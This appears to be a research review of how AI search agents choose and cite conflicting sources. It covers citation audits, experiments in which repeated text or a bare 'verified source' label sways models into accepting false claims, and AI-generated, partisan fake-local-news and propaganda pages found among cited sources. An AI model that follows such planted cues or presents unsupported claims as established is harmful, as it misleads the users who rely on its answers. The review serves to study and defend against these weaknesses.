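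Some evidence suggests that right-leaning sources were still scarce among the sources AI systems cited in late 2026. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) reports an experiment that needed a politically balanced set of articles on five questions about the US midterm elections. The researcher started with articles that AI systems had cited in September 2026, but for three of the questions, these included too few right-leaning articles, and the researcher had to look for others elsewhere. Five questions are too few to estimate how common this shortage is.

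Whether the cited sources lean left or right varies with the country and the comparison. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) found that, in Iceland, one system cited news outlets whose audiences were to the right of the population. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cite fewer left-leaning sources, and more centrist and right-leaning ones, than ordinary Google results. This is compatible with Yang's findings, since sources can lean left overall but less so than those in ordinary Google results.

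The sources agents cite also depend on the task. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), search-enabled GPT models mostly cited fact-checking sites when asked to check political claims.

A company can also decide that its agent won't answer a contested question. Aral and colleagues found that Google showed AI Overviews for 1% of Covid queries in 2024 and 66% in 2025. Only half of the Covid answers listed any references, compared with 92% of answers on other subjects. They link the increase in Covid answers to President Trump's order ending federal efforts against online misinformation. The timing fits, but Google was expanding AI Overviews on every subject that year, and the sample contained only 74 Covid queries.

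### Why rankings of the most-cited sites disagree

Marketing firms that help companies get cited by AI systems publish their own rankings of the most-cited sites. These rankings can help in deciding what to investigate, but they often differ, and can differ even if every firm counts correctly.

One reason is that the percentages have different denominators. In Yang's data, Reuters received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models but about 4.4% of all their citations, because news made up about 19% of the total. Reuters appeared in at most 8% of the models' 22,476 answers. A firm could truthfully report any of these three figures as Reuters' share.

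The choice of queries matters at least as much. Questions about headphones will favour review sites, and questions about symptoms will favour hospitals and health publishers. Firms also have to decide what counts as one source. YouTube tops the American health ranking if they count it as a single site, but that treats Mass General Brigham's channel and The Infographics Show as the same source.

A ranking can also change from one day or device to the next. Grossman and colleagues made trivial edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's", which changed the sources in AI Overviews much more than those in ordinary search results. Zhen and colleagues found that the website and app of the same Chinese AI system shared only about half of their cited sites.

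### What citation counts can't show

An agent can cite a page while rejecting its claims. An answer explaining why the CDC's new text on autism is misleading would probably cite that text, which would add to the CDC's citation count. A citation may not even support the sentence it follows. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements they could check. In one case, an AI Overview told a parent to keep their child awake after a bump on the head, although none of the cited pages gave that advice.

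The same researchers used a language model to grade the answers against criteria written by doctors. Answers whose citations supported them better were no more accurate or complete, and answers without citations scored about as well as answers with them (40.4% of the available points, compared with 39.2%). This may be because the model writes mostly from memory and then looks for pages that match. If so, its citations are better evidence of which pages match its beliefs than of which sources it deferred to.

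A page can shape an answer without being cited, as the first section described. Systems also list sources that they never cite in the text of the answer. Zhen and colleagues found that this was true of 39% of the sources listed by two of the Chinese systems, which mark where each source is used. Some content comes from no retrieved page. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rank products and brands, 16% of the names in its rankings appeared in none of the search extracts it was given.

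Citation counts also treat all sources equally, so they don't show how much each one influenced the answer. Before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, an AI Overview declared Paul the winner and cited several sources. Grossman and colleagues found that only one of them, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said he had won.

Finally, a skew in citations may come from the pages available rather than the model's preferences. If nine in ten pages on a subject take one side, an agent that picked at random would mostly cite that side. Zha and Chang think the scarcity of prominent local health websites may partly explain why AI Overviews cite so few of them in smaller countries. Separating the two causes requires giving a model a fixed set of pages, as the experiments in the next section do.

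Even a perfect record of citations would often fit several policies. In the drug example, an agent that cited pages A, F and G once each might have counted independent sources, judged the arguments or reported the dispute. An agent that cited only F might have deferred to the health agency, or read all seven pages and found F's evidence the strongest. The table therefore shows where the record conflicts with a policy more reliably than it shows which policy an agent follows.

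| Policy | What its citations would look like | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to experts and official bodies | Mostly government, academic and professional pages | AI Overviews cite fewer government and academic pages than ordinary Google results do. Chinese systems cite government sites more on law and health than on most consumer topics. |
| Follow the majority or average | A broad sample of the pages on each side | AI answers cite about four pages on average. The audits don't record which side each page took. |
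| Count independent sources | Original reports and studies, with few reprints | OpenAI's models favoured Reuters and the Associated Press, whose reports many other outlets reprint. The audits don't trace pages to a common origin. |
| Trust the best track record | Sources that were accurate on similar questions | About 90% to 96% of rated news citations in spring 2025 went to highly rated outlets, but the ratings only partly measure past accuracy. |
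| Judge the arguments | Trials and data that support what the agent writes | In health answers, cited pages supported about 57% of the statements that researchers could check. |
| Report the dispute | Sources on each side, and no verdict | A third of AI Overviews on debate questions opened with a yes or a no. Right-leaning outlets received about 1% of news citations or less in spring 2025. |

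## How models choose between conflicting sources in controlled tests

Researchers have given models fixed sets of conflicting sources and changed one thing at a time, such as who published a claim or how often it appears. These experiments show whether models respond to the cues the policies rely on, including official status, expertise, and the number and independence of sources.

### How models rank invented sources

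Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts. They used invented people, buildings and companies so no model could answer from memory. One pair gives two dates of birth for a woman called Sarah Kim, 15 October 1986 and 14 August 1987. The model receives two tables of facts about her, identical except for the date of birth, and has to pick a date.

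The sources are also invented. One table might come from the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights and the other from a local newspaper, a private person or a social media account called @GrantedMortal7505. The researchers measured how much naming the sources changed the model's answer:

preference = P(answer | sources named) − P(answer | no sources named)

Suppose a model gives the first date a probability of 50% when neither table has a source, and 62% when the registry supports the first date and the account supports the second. Its preference for the registry is then 12 percentage points. Many models favour a table because of its position, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders.

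All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one without. Overall, they ranked government bodies above newspapers, and newspapers above private individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government bodies and newspapers above both private individuals and social media accounts. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

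This ranking resembles the first policy, deferring to official bodies, and is a sensible default for a date of birth. Popularity is a weaker reason for trust, because Google's study included gossip sites that were popular but inaccurate. Training may reinforce the ranking. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a grading rubric that puts official regulatory documents first, followed by independent research institutions, credible media, corporate communications and personal blogs.

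A developer can't reliably discover how a model ranks sources by asking it. Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, in 195 combinations of model and comparison. In 38 of them, the model's answer contradicted the preference it had shown when choosing between facts.

### When repetition outweighs authority

The researchers then set a government source against social media accounts in three arrangements designed to distinguish a real majority from repetition. The last column shows how far each arrangement shifted the models' preferences on average, compared with a conflict between one government source and one account.

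| What supports the social media answer | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 |
| The same two accounts, named together above one table | 6.2 |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 30.0 |

When the table appeared twice, every model preferred the social media source, whether the table was attributed to one account or two. When the table appeared once but was attributed to two accounts, the models still preferred the government source.

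No sensible way of counting sources produces this pattern. A second account should add weight only if it found Sarah Kim's date of birth independently of the first, whether the answer appears in one table or two. Showing one account's table twice should never add weight. The models therefore treated repetition as extra evidence, which is the mistake described in the argument about dependent sources, and they also gave little weight to a second source when its text wasn't repeated.

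In the drug example, a model with these habits would probably answer yes because A's text appears five times, even though page F comes from the type of source the model ranks highest.

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested the effect of repeated news reports on four models. They showed the models 80 false claims about invented people, supported by one report or by three identical reports from different outlets. In some cases, they added a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source.

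| Model | False claims accepted: one report | Three copies | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmations and ignored the note. For the Gemini models, the rise from one report to three copies was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro adjusted for the note, but too much. Three reprints of one story should count as much as a single report, which it had accepted 64% of the time. With the note, it accepted no claims, true or false.

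Gemini 2.5 Pro also accepted every false claim when the three reports used different wording, although different wording is only weak evidence that reporters worked separately. phi4 accepted fewer identical reports when they carried the names of Reuters, the Associated Press and the BBC than when they carried the names of invented outlets. A human editor could sensibly react the same way, since it would be odd for three rival organisations to publish the same words.

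### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, telling the model that repetition shouldn't influence its choice. This weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking of sources.

They had more success with training, which they tested on Gemma-3-4B, one of their smallest models. They kept one copy of the model unchanged as a "teacher" and trained another as a "student". The teacher saw each conflict once, while the student also saw a version in which one table appeared twice. Training pushed the student's answers towards the teacher's by reducing this quantity:

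loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The larger term penalises the student for changing its answer when a table is repeated, and the smaller term keeps its other answers close to the original model's.

This training, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. The largest reduction was in conflicts between a government source and a table with no source, where repeating a table shifted preferences by 9.6 points instead of 45.9. The student model kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government source. The training examples included only newspapers and private individuals, so what the student learned carried over to government bodies and social media.

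The training also brought the results for two accounts with separate tables closer to those for two accounts sharing a table, so an independent second source probably lost some influence too. This is a drawback for anyone who wants an agent to count independent sources. The student learned to discount repeated text, which is easier than learning where each account got its information.

Another approach is to remove the copies before the model reads them. In a simulated stream of news, Metales and colleagues grouped near-identical reports and showed the model one from each group. Across four models, acceptance of copied false claims fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while acceptance of true claims fell by at most 4.2 points. This text matching missed copies that a language model had reworded.

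### Admitting that the sources don't settle the question

When no sources are named, a model has no basis for choosing between the two tables' birthdays for Sarah Kim. Yet when Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", nine of the 13 models gave it a probability of 20% or less. Naming the sources made little difference for most of them. OLMo-2-32B gave the option 0.2% in both cases, while Qwen2.5-32B gave it 59% without sources and 46% with them. The models that gave the option a higher probability still ranked the sources in much the same way.

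This matters for the sixth policy, reporting the dispute, because an agent has to recognise that the evidence is inconclusive before it can tell the reader so. But forcing a model to choose can also make it look more credulous than it is. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of false claims from a single report when it had to answer true or false. When Metales and colleagues let it answer "unsure", it accepted 11% and was unsure about the rest. Repetition still had an effect with this option, as three copies of the report raised acceptance to 59%.

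### What the word "verified" does

The tests described so far used questions that models couldn't answer from their own knowledge. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) used trivia questions that models could often already answer. They asked eight models each question, then asked again with a note that began "According to the verified source, the answer is" and gave a wrong answer. With the note, seven of the models got 45% to 88% of their previously correct answers wrong. The eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, gave no more wrong answers with the note than without it.

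In all five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion overturned the fewest answers and a "verified" source overturned the most. A similar note from a user who claimed to be an expert had less effect in most models.

These results are worrying because the note identifies no source and gives no reasons. Anyone can type "verified" next to a false claim on a web page. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that naming a source changes the weight a model gives to evidence, even when nothing confirms that the evidence came from that source.

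The effect may be smaller when the model is given good evidence. Tang and Lin's experiment provided an excerpt meant to settle each question, and a contradicting specialist reversed at most 23% of right answers. Kumar and Chopra's models had only their memory to compare with the note. Some deference is also desirable, since a source may have information that the model lacks. Kumar and Chopra recommend that future tests measure both how often models reject false claims and how often they use true ones.

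Companies already train models not to agree with users just to please them, but this may not protect against misleading sources. Kumar and Chopra identified the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes prompts with a source's endorsement from prompts without one. Removing this pattern in three open-weight models reduced agreement with wrong sources by 64 to 78 percentage points. Removing the corresponding pattern for users' endorsements reduced that agreement by 11 points at most. Deference to sources and deference to users seem partly separate, so a developer would have to test for both.

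### Experts, friends and other models

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models 900 yes-or-no questions and told them which answer a group had unanimously given. They described the group as experts, friends or other language models. The group was right half the time, so its answer carried no information. The table shows how often the models gave the same answer as a group of nine when the group was wrong.

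| Type of question | Nine experts | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about as much influence as other language models. Some of these errors would have happened anyway, particularly on moral questions, where the models' answers differed from the expected ones 13% to 38% of the time when no group was involved. The gap in influence between experts and other language models is more informative, and it was at least as large for moral questions as for factual ones. That is hard to justify if expertise gives someone less authority over values than over facts.

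In another test, models received opposite answers from one person and one language model. They rarely changed their original answer. When they did, 81% to 95% of the changes were towards the person if that person was labelled an expert, but only 28% to 40% if the person was labelled a friend. The models had no way to check whether the "expert" label was accurate.

### Outlet names and political leaning

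Real outlets have reputations that invented ones lack. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, gave five models 1,340 questions about news events in 2024. With each question came one article from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet, and the models had to write an answer with citations. The researchers calculated

index = (left citations − right citations) ÷ (left citations + right citations)

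The index ranged from 5% to 11%, where 10% means 55 citations of left-leaning articles for every 45 of right-leaning ones. Removing the outlets' names greatly reduced the leftward lean, and swapping the names between articles almost completely reversed it. GPT-4o identified an article's leaning 99.8% of the time from the outlet's name, but only 64% of the time from the text alone.

The models were therefore responding mainly to outlets' names, possibly because they had learned that certain outlets have good reputations for accuracy. The right-leaning outlets in the sample may have had worse reputations, so this doesn't show that the models favour a political side. Dai and colleagues decided against removing names as a remedy because names also help a model avoid unreliable sources.

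The lean is much smaller than the one in Yang's citation counts, where left-leaning outlets received about 20 to 50 times as many citations as right-leaning ones. Much of that gap probably comes from which pages the search engines return. But a model with only two articles can easily cite both, and the same preference might have a larger effect when the model chooses from many.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found similar preferences in 12 models. For 3,855 news events, each model chose among articles from the left, the centre and the right. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, even when those outlets' names appeared above right-leaning articles. Asking the models not to be biased did little to help, and similar instructions usually increased the lean in Dai and colleagues' experiment.

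Some of these preferences were reasonable. When Khan and colleagues attached the names of different journals to research papers with equivalent content, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and 19% for papers on computer vision. An agent that trusts a medical journal on medicine is using the journal's credentials much as Goldman suggests. Other preferences made less sense. Models treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave the year it was founded or the number of years since its founding.

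### How far the results apply to current agents

The models Schuster and colleagues tested had to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning, and could not search for more evidence. The facts were equally plausible, so the models had little basis for choosing between them except the sources and the repetition. An agent on the web can look for the original report or notice that a study has only 40 patients. Many of the models in these experiments are small or date from 2024 and 2025.

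Newer agents that reason and search do prefer particular sources. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, search the web for products, hotels and research papers. The researchers compared pairs of items in which one met an extra user requirement and the agent chose only one. When the worse item came from a site the model favoured and the better one from a site it avoided, agents typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. When the sites were swapped, they chose it 2% of the time. In the Qwen and Llama families, the newer models had stronger preferences than the older ones.

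This may happen partly because models learn a source's track record in training and then apply it too widely. Song and colleagues trained three small models on choices between products from two invented shops, one of which supplied the better product 80% of the time. Afterwards, the models chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time even when both products met the requirements equally well. In a separate test, existing models relied less on the shop's name when they could see both prices. Relying on a source's reputation is reasonable when evidence is missing, but a search agent can often find that evidence by opening another page.

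There is less evidence on factual disputes, such as whether a drug saves lives, than on choices such as which hotel to book. *DRNOISE* (2026) gave research agents tasks that they could solve from the available records, then added one plausible document that stated a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points in four models that had done well without that document. The records were still available, but the agents didn't consistently find and use them. The ability to search therefore helps only if an agent keeps checking after it finds a direct answer.

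It is less clear how much repetition sways current agents. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites a benchmark, DeepHalluBench, in which research agents favoured evidence that they found early or repeatedly. But identical copies affected Gemini 2.5 Pro much less than they affected the small models, so reprints may not shift a current agent's answer by 30 points. A better estimate would come from giving the agent pages A, F and G, then all seven pages, and comparing its answers. The test should include reworded reprints, since Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted those every time.

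## Copied, partisan and planted pages among the sources agents use

The harm repetition does on the real web depends on how many independent sources are behind the pages an agent finds. The citation audits described earlier didn't measure this, but other researchers have studied how often news outlets copy one another, how many cited pages appear to be AI-generated, and how often chatbots cite sites with a hidden political purpose.

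### Reprinted and rewritten news

Metales and colleagues searched a random sample of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share was probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and would have missed many copies. Of the 12,243 groups of matching articles, 835 spanned six or more outlets.

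The researchers also classified 150 matched pairs. News agencies supplied the text in 52 of them, papers with the same owner shared it in 40, and most of the other genuine copies were licensed articles or press releases. The remaining 27 pairs were false matches caused by standard text such as login notices, but removing such text barely changed the overall share.

Huo's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026), an investigation for the US broadcaster NPR, spread in this way. Radio stations in Kentucky and Texas carried it under the same headline, a user of a conservative forum reposted its opening, and a news site summarised it. An agent that found all four pages would still be relying on a single investigation.

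Text-matching software can find most plain reprints. The detector that Metales and colleagues used caught 92% of lightly edited ones, but an agent that relies on it can still be badly wrong. If the agent runs it on pages B to E in the drug example, and each reprint has an independent 8% chance of being missed, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.92⁴, or 28%. Counting one missed reprint as a second independent yes would raise the agent's probability that the drug lowers mortality from 20% to 50%. Two missed reprints would raise it to 80%.

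The same detector caught none of the articles that three language models had reworded. The researchers therefore tried comparing the names, numbers, dates and quotations in two reports:

novelty = items in the later report that the earlier one lacks ÷ all items in the later report

If a report contains ten such items and eight of them are in an earlier report, its novelty is 0.2. Metales and colleagues treated any report below 0.4 as a copy. This threshold caught 91% of the articles that one model had reworded and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports.

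The novelty test worked much less well on stories that journalists had rewritten themselves. The researchers collected pairs of articles from different outlets that seemed to cover the same event in different words. They classified 100 pairs as independent and 63 as relying on the same source, such as one agency story or one interview. The test caught only 17% of those 63, because reporters usually add details of their own. So even after an agent removes every obvious reprint, a large share of the remaining reports of an event may not be independent.

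These findings count most against following the majority. The case for counting independent sources still holds, but the counting is harder because the agent has to read each page to find where its information came from. A grading rubric in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* applies this approach by grouping an answer's sources by "evidence root" and requiring at least two roots. An analysis that adds its own verification to someone else's report counts as a second root, much as Goldman's partial independence would suggest.

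Some models can avoid treating repetition of a weak source as confirmation when the pages show their sources. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested 12 models on sets of pages that all traced back to one weak origin, such as an anonymous forum post whose writer admitted to guessing. Seven models presented the claim as established in 29% to 96% of cases. The other five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so in at most 5% of cases and still accepted most claims backed by independent records.

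A model can also recognize that a claim has a weak origin but fail to pass that judgment on. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly, it judged 97 of 100 weak cases correctly. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 final answers called the claim established. Passing on GPT-4o's judgment as an explicit label reduced that number to three. This matters for research agents that have one model read the pages and another write the report.

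### AI-generated pages

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The four systems cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, flagged 3,056 of those, or 16%.

Pangram raised no false alarms on 200 texts that people wrote before 2022. If its actual false-alarm rate were much above 1.5%, it would probably have raised at least one, so false alarms on text like this can explain only a small part of the 16%. It is less clear how Pangram treats a recent article whose human author used AI to fix the grammar.

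AI-generated pages that Pangram misses are a bigger source of error. It missed 31% of 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated content. If it missed the same share of the AI-generated pages among those cited, the true figure would be about 23%, so the researchers treat 16% as a lower bound.

Copilot had the highest share of AI-generated sources, at about 28%, and ChatGPT the lowest, at about 7%. The share was highest for health topics. Most of these pages came from obscure sites. The 25 most-cited sites supplied about a quarter of all citations but only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages.

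An AI-generated page isn't necessarily wrong, and Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't check the pages' accuracy. An agent that is counting sources learns more by asking whether the page contains evidence of its own. A research group may use a language model to write up a real trial. But if the model only summarised other pages, its page is another dependent source, and text matching is unlikely to reveal that it draws on them.

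These findings most weaken the case for trusting the sources with the best track record. Of all the sites the four systems cited, 59% received only one citation, and a developer can't easily build up a record for thousands of obscure sites. The findings weaken the case for deferring to official bodies less, but Pangram also flagged pages on earth.gov and on PubMed Central, a US government archive of research papers. An archive's address doesn't show who or what wrote the papers it stores.

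### Political sites that look like local news

Political groups in the United States began publishing sites that imitate local newspapers well before chatbots could search the web. The Tow Center (2022), a journalism research centre that has studied these sites since 2019, described one network, Metric Media, with more than 1,200 of them.

NewsGuard tested how chatbots handle such sites before the 2026 midterm elections, and its analysts published the results in Politico on 25 September. They asked seven chatbots election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

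The share ranged from 29.2% for Grok (7 of 24 answers) to 70.8% for ChatGPT (17 of 24), so small differences between chatbots mean little. The 48.2% figure can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary voter would see such a site, because the questions involved sites that NewsGuard already had in mind. The lack of disclosure is a more reliable finding because it concerns what the chatbots did after citing a site.

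NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, so the gap may reflect the supply of pages rather than a preference in the models. The two shares add up to exactly 48.2%, which suggests that no answer cited partisan sites from both sides.

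Huo's investigation, published a month later, covered a different group of sites. When asked which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, citing a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. The site had published 16 stories, all about McCann. It was one of ten supposed local news sites that each promoted one Democrat in a competitive race. NPR couldn't establish who ran them, and the House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement.

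Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited such sites in 19 answers, about half of those NPR tested. Google's products avoided promoting them, according to Huo. The pages were available to both companies, so the difference must lie in how each finds, ranks or selects sources.

McCann may well have had the most detailed plan, and a campaign's own material is a reasonable source for what a candidate proposes. But a reader who would discount a campaign leaflet has no reason to discount a local paper. Each of the ten candidates was also the only subject of a second site, which published opinion articles urging people to vote for them. An agent that found both sites might take them for two local sources that had independently reached the same view. Metales and colleagues consider coordinated sites that don't copy each other an unsolved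 problem, because neither text matching nor the novelty test would connect them.

These sites most undermine the policy of reporting the dispute, because it depends on telling readers who holds each view. An answer that attributes a claim to the Kalamazoo Beacon doesn't tell the reader who is behind the site. Relying on track records works better here than it did with AI-generated pages, provided the agent gives little weight to a site without one. The Alaska Independent, which belongs to a progressive network, registered its web address on 30 May 2026, so by September its record could not have reached four months. An agent that recognised sources by name might have confused it with the Juneau Independent, an unconnected outlet that had exposed it.

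### State propaganda and data voids

Researchers disagree about why chatbots sometimes cite state propaganda. One explanation is that propagandists flood the web with false stories so that AI systems will pick them up. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (March 2025) describes a NewsGuard study of Pravda, a Moscow-based network of sites. NewsGuard said Pravda aimed to influence chatbots' answers more than to persuade readers directly, and found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. A Lawfare article similarly argues that state outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media, often mainly to reach AI models.

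The other explanation is data voids, topics that reliable sources have barely covered. A search on such a topic returns whatever exists, which may be propaganda. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested the two explanations in April 2025. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions based on Russian disinformation, with repeated runs in Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 answers.

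Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Copilot produced almost all of those 34 citations, which came in response to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. The researchers had expected flooding to produce citations on widely covered topics too. They also criticised NewsGuard's audit for not publishing its full list of questions and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation along with those that repeated it.

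The result is good evidence that Pravda had not broadly influenced these chatbots, but weaker evidence about what its operators intended. A flood of stories on obscure subjects would produce the same pattern, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a data void artificially. The 416 answers to 13 questions also carry much less information than 416 separate tests would, because three of the chatbots gave nearly the same verdict each time they were asked the same question.

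The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Developers can block the networks responsible if flooding is the main problem. But if the main problem is data voids, blocking leaves the agent with nothing to read, and someone has to publish reliable material on the neglected topics.

In a data void, most pages may come from one propaganda network, so majority voting is the worst of the six policies. Deferring to official bodies helps little when no health agency or university has covered the subject, and an agent must also avoid treating a government's propaganda outlet as an official authority. Reporting the dispute can go wrong too, since about a third of the answers that cited Pravda without endorsing its claims presented its stories as part of "conflicting reports". Counting independent sources works best, because twenty pages from one network count once. If the network would publish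 the claim whether or not it was true, even that one source is worthless, and the agent should report that it found no useful evidence.

### The NPR and NewsGuard test

A more recent test gave better results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes an experiment with NewsGuard on 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread. The narratives first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. For each one, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the narrative was true. In mid-July 2026 they put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, and to four search engines.

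The chatbots debunked the false story about three quarters of the time on average. To count as a debunking, an answer had to correct the story at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. For example, all six chatbots rejected the premise when the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery. Russia had shelled it, but outlets aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine.

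NPR also compared how often each kind of tool failed to challenge a false story at all. Chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, and the AI summaries above search results failed more often than either. The comparison was lenient towards the search engines, since a page of results counted as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

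NewsGuard's involvement makes the good result more convincing, because the company sells protection against unreliable sources and had little to gain from such a result. But 15 narratives are a small sample, and NewsGuard had already fact-checked all of them, so better corrections may have been available online than for most new falsehoods. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use.

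The chatbots' advantage seems to have come from how they used the pages they found, and probably not from avoiding propaganda sites, since AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely similar rates to search engines. For example, when asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT traced the reported numbers to Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. This favours letting the agent judge the evidence itself, and also shows that an agent looked for a claim's origin without a rule requiring it.

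That judgment sometimes fails. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video impersonating the magazine. An agent that trusted *Le Point* for its good record would have made the same mistake unless it had looked for the article. Meta AI warned that it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in its sixth paragraph. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did, although this doesn't show that the sources caused the failures.

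All the questions were in English, so the results may not carry over to other languages. NPR also reports a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government and leaders more favourably when researchers asked in Chinese. The researchers found the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom. Where a government controls most publishing in a language, most pages, the official bodies and the best-known outlets may all repeat its view. An agent that searches only in that language may then find no independent source.

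## Who sets the source policy, and whether the agent follows it

One way to keep copied, partisan and planted pages out of an agent's answers is to confine the agent to a curated corpus, a fixed collection of documents that people have vetted. A looser option is to let the agent search the web but ask it to prefer certain sites. Researchers in Iceland tried both before a national referendum.

### A curated corpus and the open web

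Evrópuvefur is a University of Iceland website that answers the public's questions about the European Union. It receives state funding but is editorially independent. In 2026 its staff were preparing to relaunch it with AI-written answers before Iceland's 29 August vote on whether to resume talks about joining the EU. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* reports a trial of the new system, which used Google's Gemini models.

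The researchers had a model write 287 questions covering the debate. The system answered each one twice, once from about 670 of the website's own articles and once from the open web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs, whom the paper calls domain experts, then made 551 evaluations of 449 answers. They marked each answer against seven yes-or-no criteria and separately flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

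| | Curated corpus | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Of those: factually accurate | 89% | 85% |
| Of those: relevant sources | 78% | 65% |
| Of those: publishable with minor edits | 87% | 72% |
| Answers with at least one flagged source | 6% (16 of 262) | 35% (65 of 187) |

The website's articles dated from 2011 to 2013, so they often had nothing on the current debate. The model usually said so instead of guessing, which is arguably what a public service should want. When the articles did cover a question, the answers were at least as good as those from the web, though the two sets of answers were to different questions.

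The last row isn't a fair comparison, because reviewers could flag the curated articles only for being out of date, while they could flag web pages as untrustworthy or irrelevant. Of the 110 flags on web pages, 87 were for untrustworthiness. Reviewers most often complained that a page came from a partisan outlet or was an opinion piece. Most flags were one reviewer's judgment, and the researchers acknowledge that the reviewers may have had pro-EU views. Reviewers flagged 27% of the citations to one broadcaster that openly opposes the EU.

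### Why good writing was a poor guide to the sources

Reviewers thought that 73% of the web answers with a flagged source read well in Icelandic, compared with 83% of those without one. The difference was not statistically significant. Even if it is real, a web answer that reads well would still have about a 32% chance of having a flagged source, compared with 35% for web answers overall.

We would expect this when the same model writes every answer, because the prose depends on the model and not on whether the pages it found are sound. One reviewer flagged a web page for being badly written and strangely laid out, "which is always a sign of unreliability". Whether or not that's always true, someone who reads only the agent's summary can't see how the page was written or laid out.

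The reviewers' overall verdict was more informative. They considered 47% of the answers with flagged sources publishable, compared with 81% of the others. But the same person usually made both judgments, and a reviewer who had just flagged a source would naturally hesitate to call the answer publishable.

### What a list of trusted domains changed

The prompt for web search listed just under 100 domains, mostly those of EU institutions, governments, statistics offices and international organisations. It included an instruction to prefer them to blogs, opinion columns and unfamiliar outlets. To measure the effect, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro answer all 287 questions twice more with the same search tool, once with the full prompt and once with only the section on choosing sources removed. They checked whether the domain of each cited page was on the list.

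The instruction with the list raised the share of citations going to listed domains from 12% (of 1,330) to 21% (of 1,183), but about four in five still went elsewhere.

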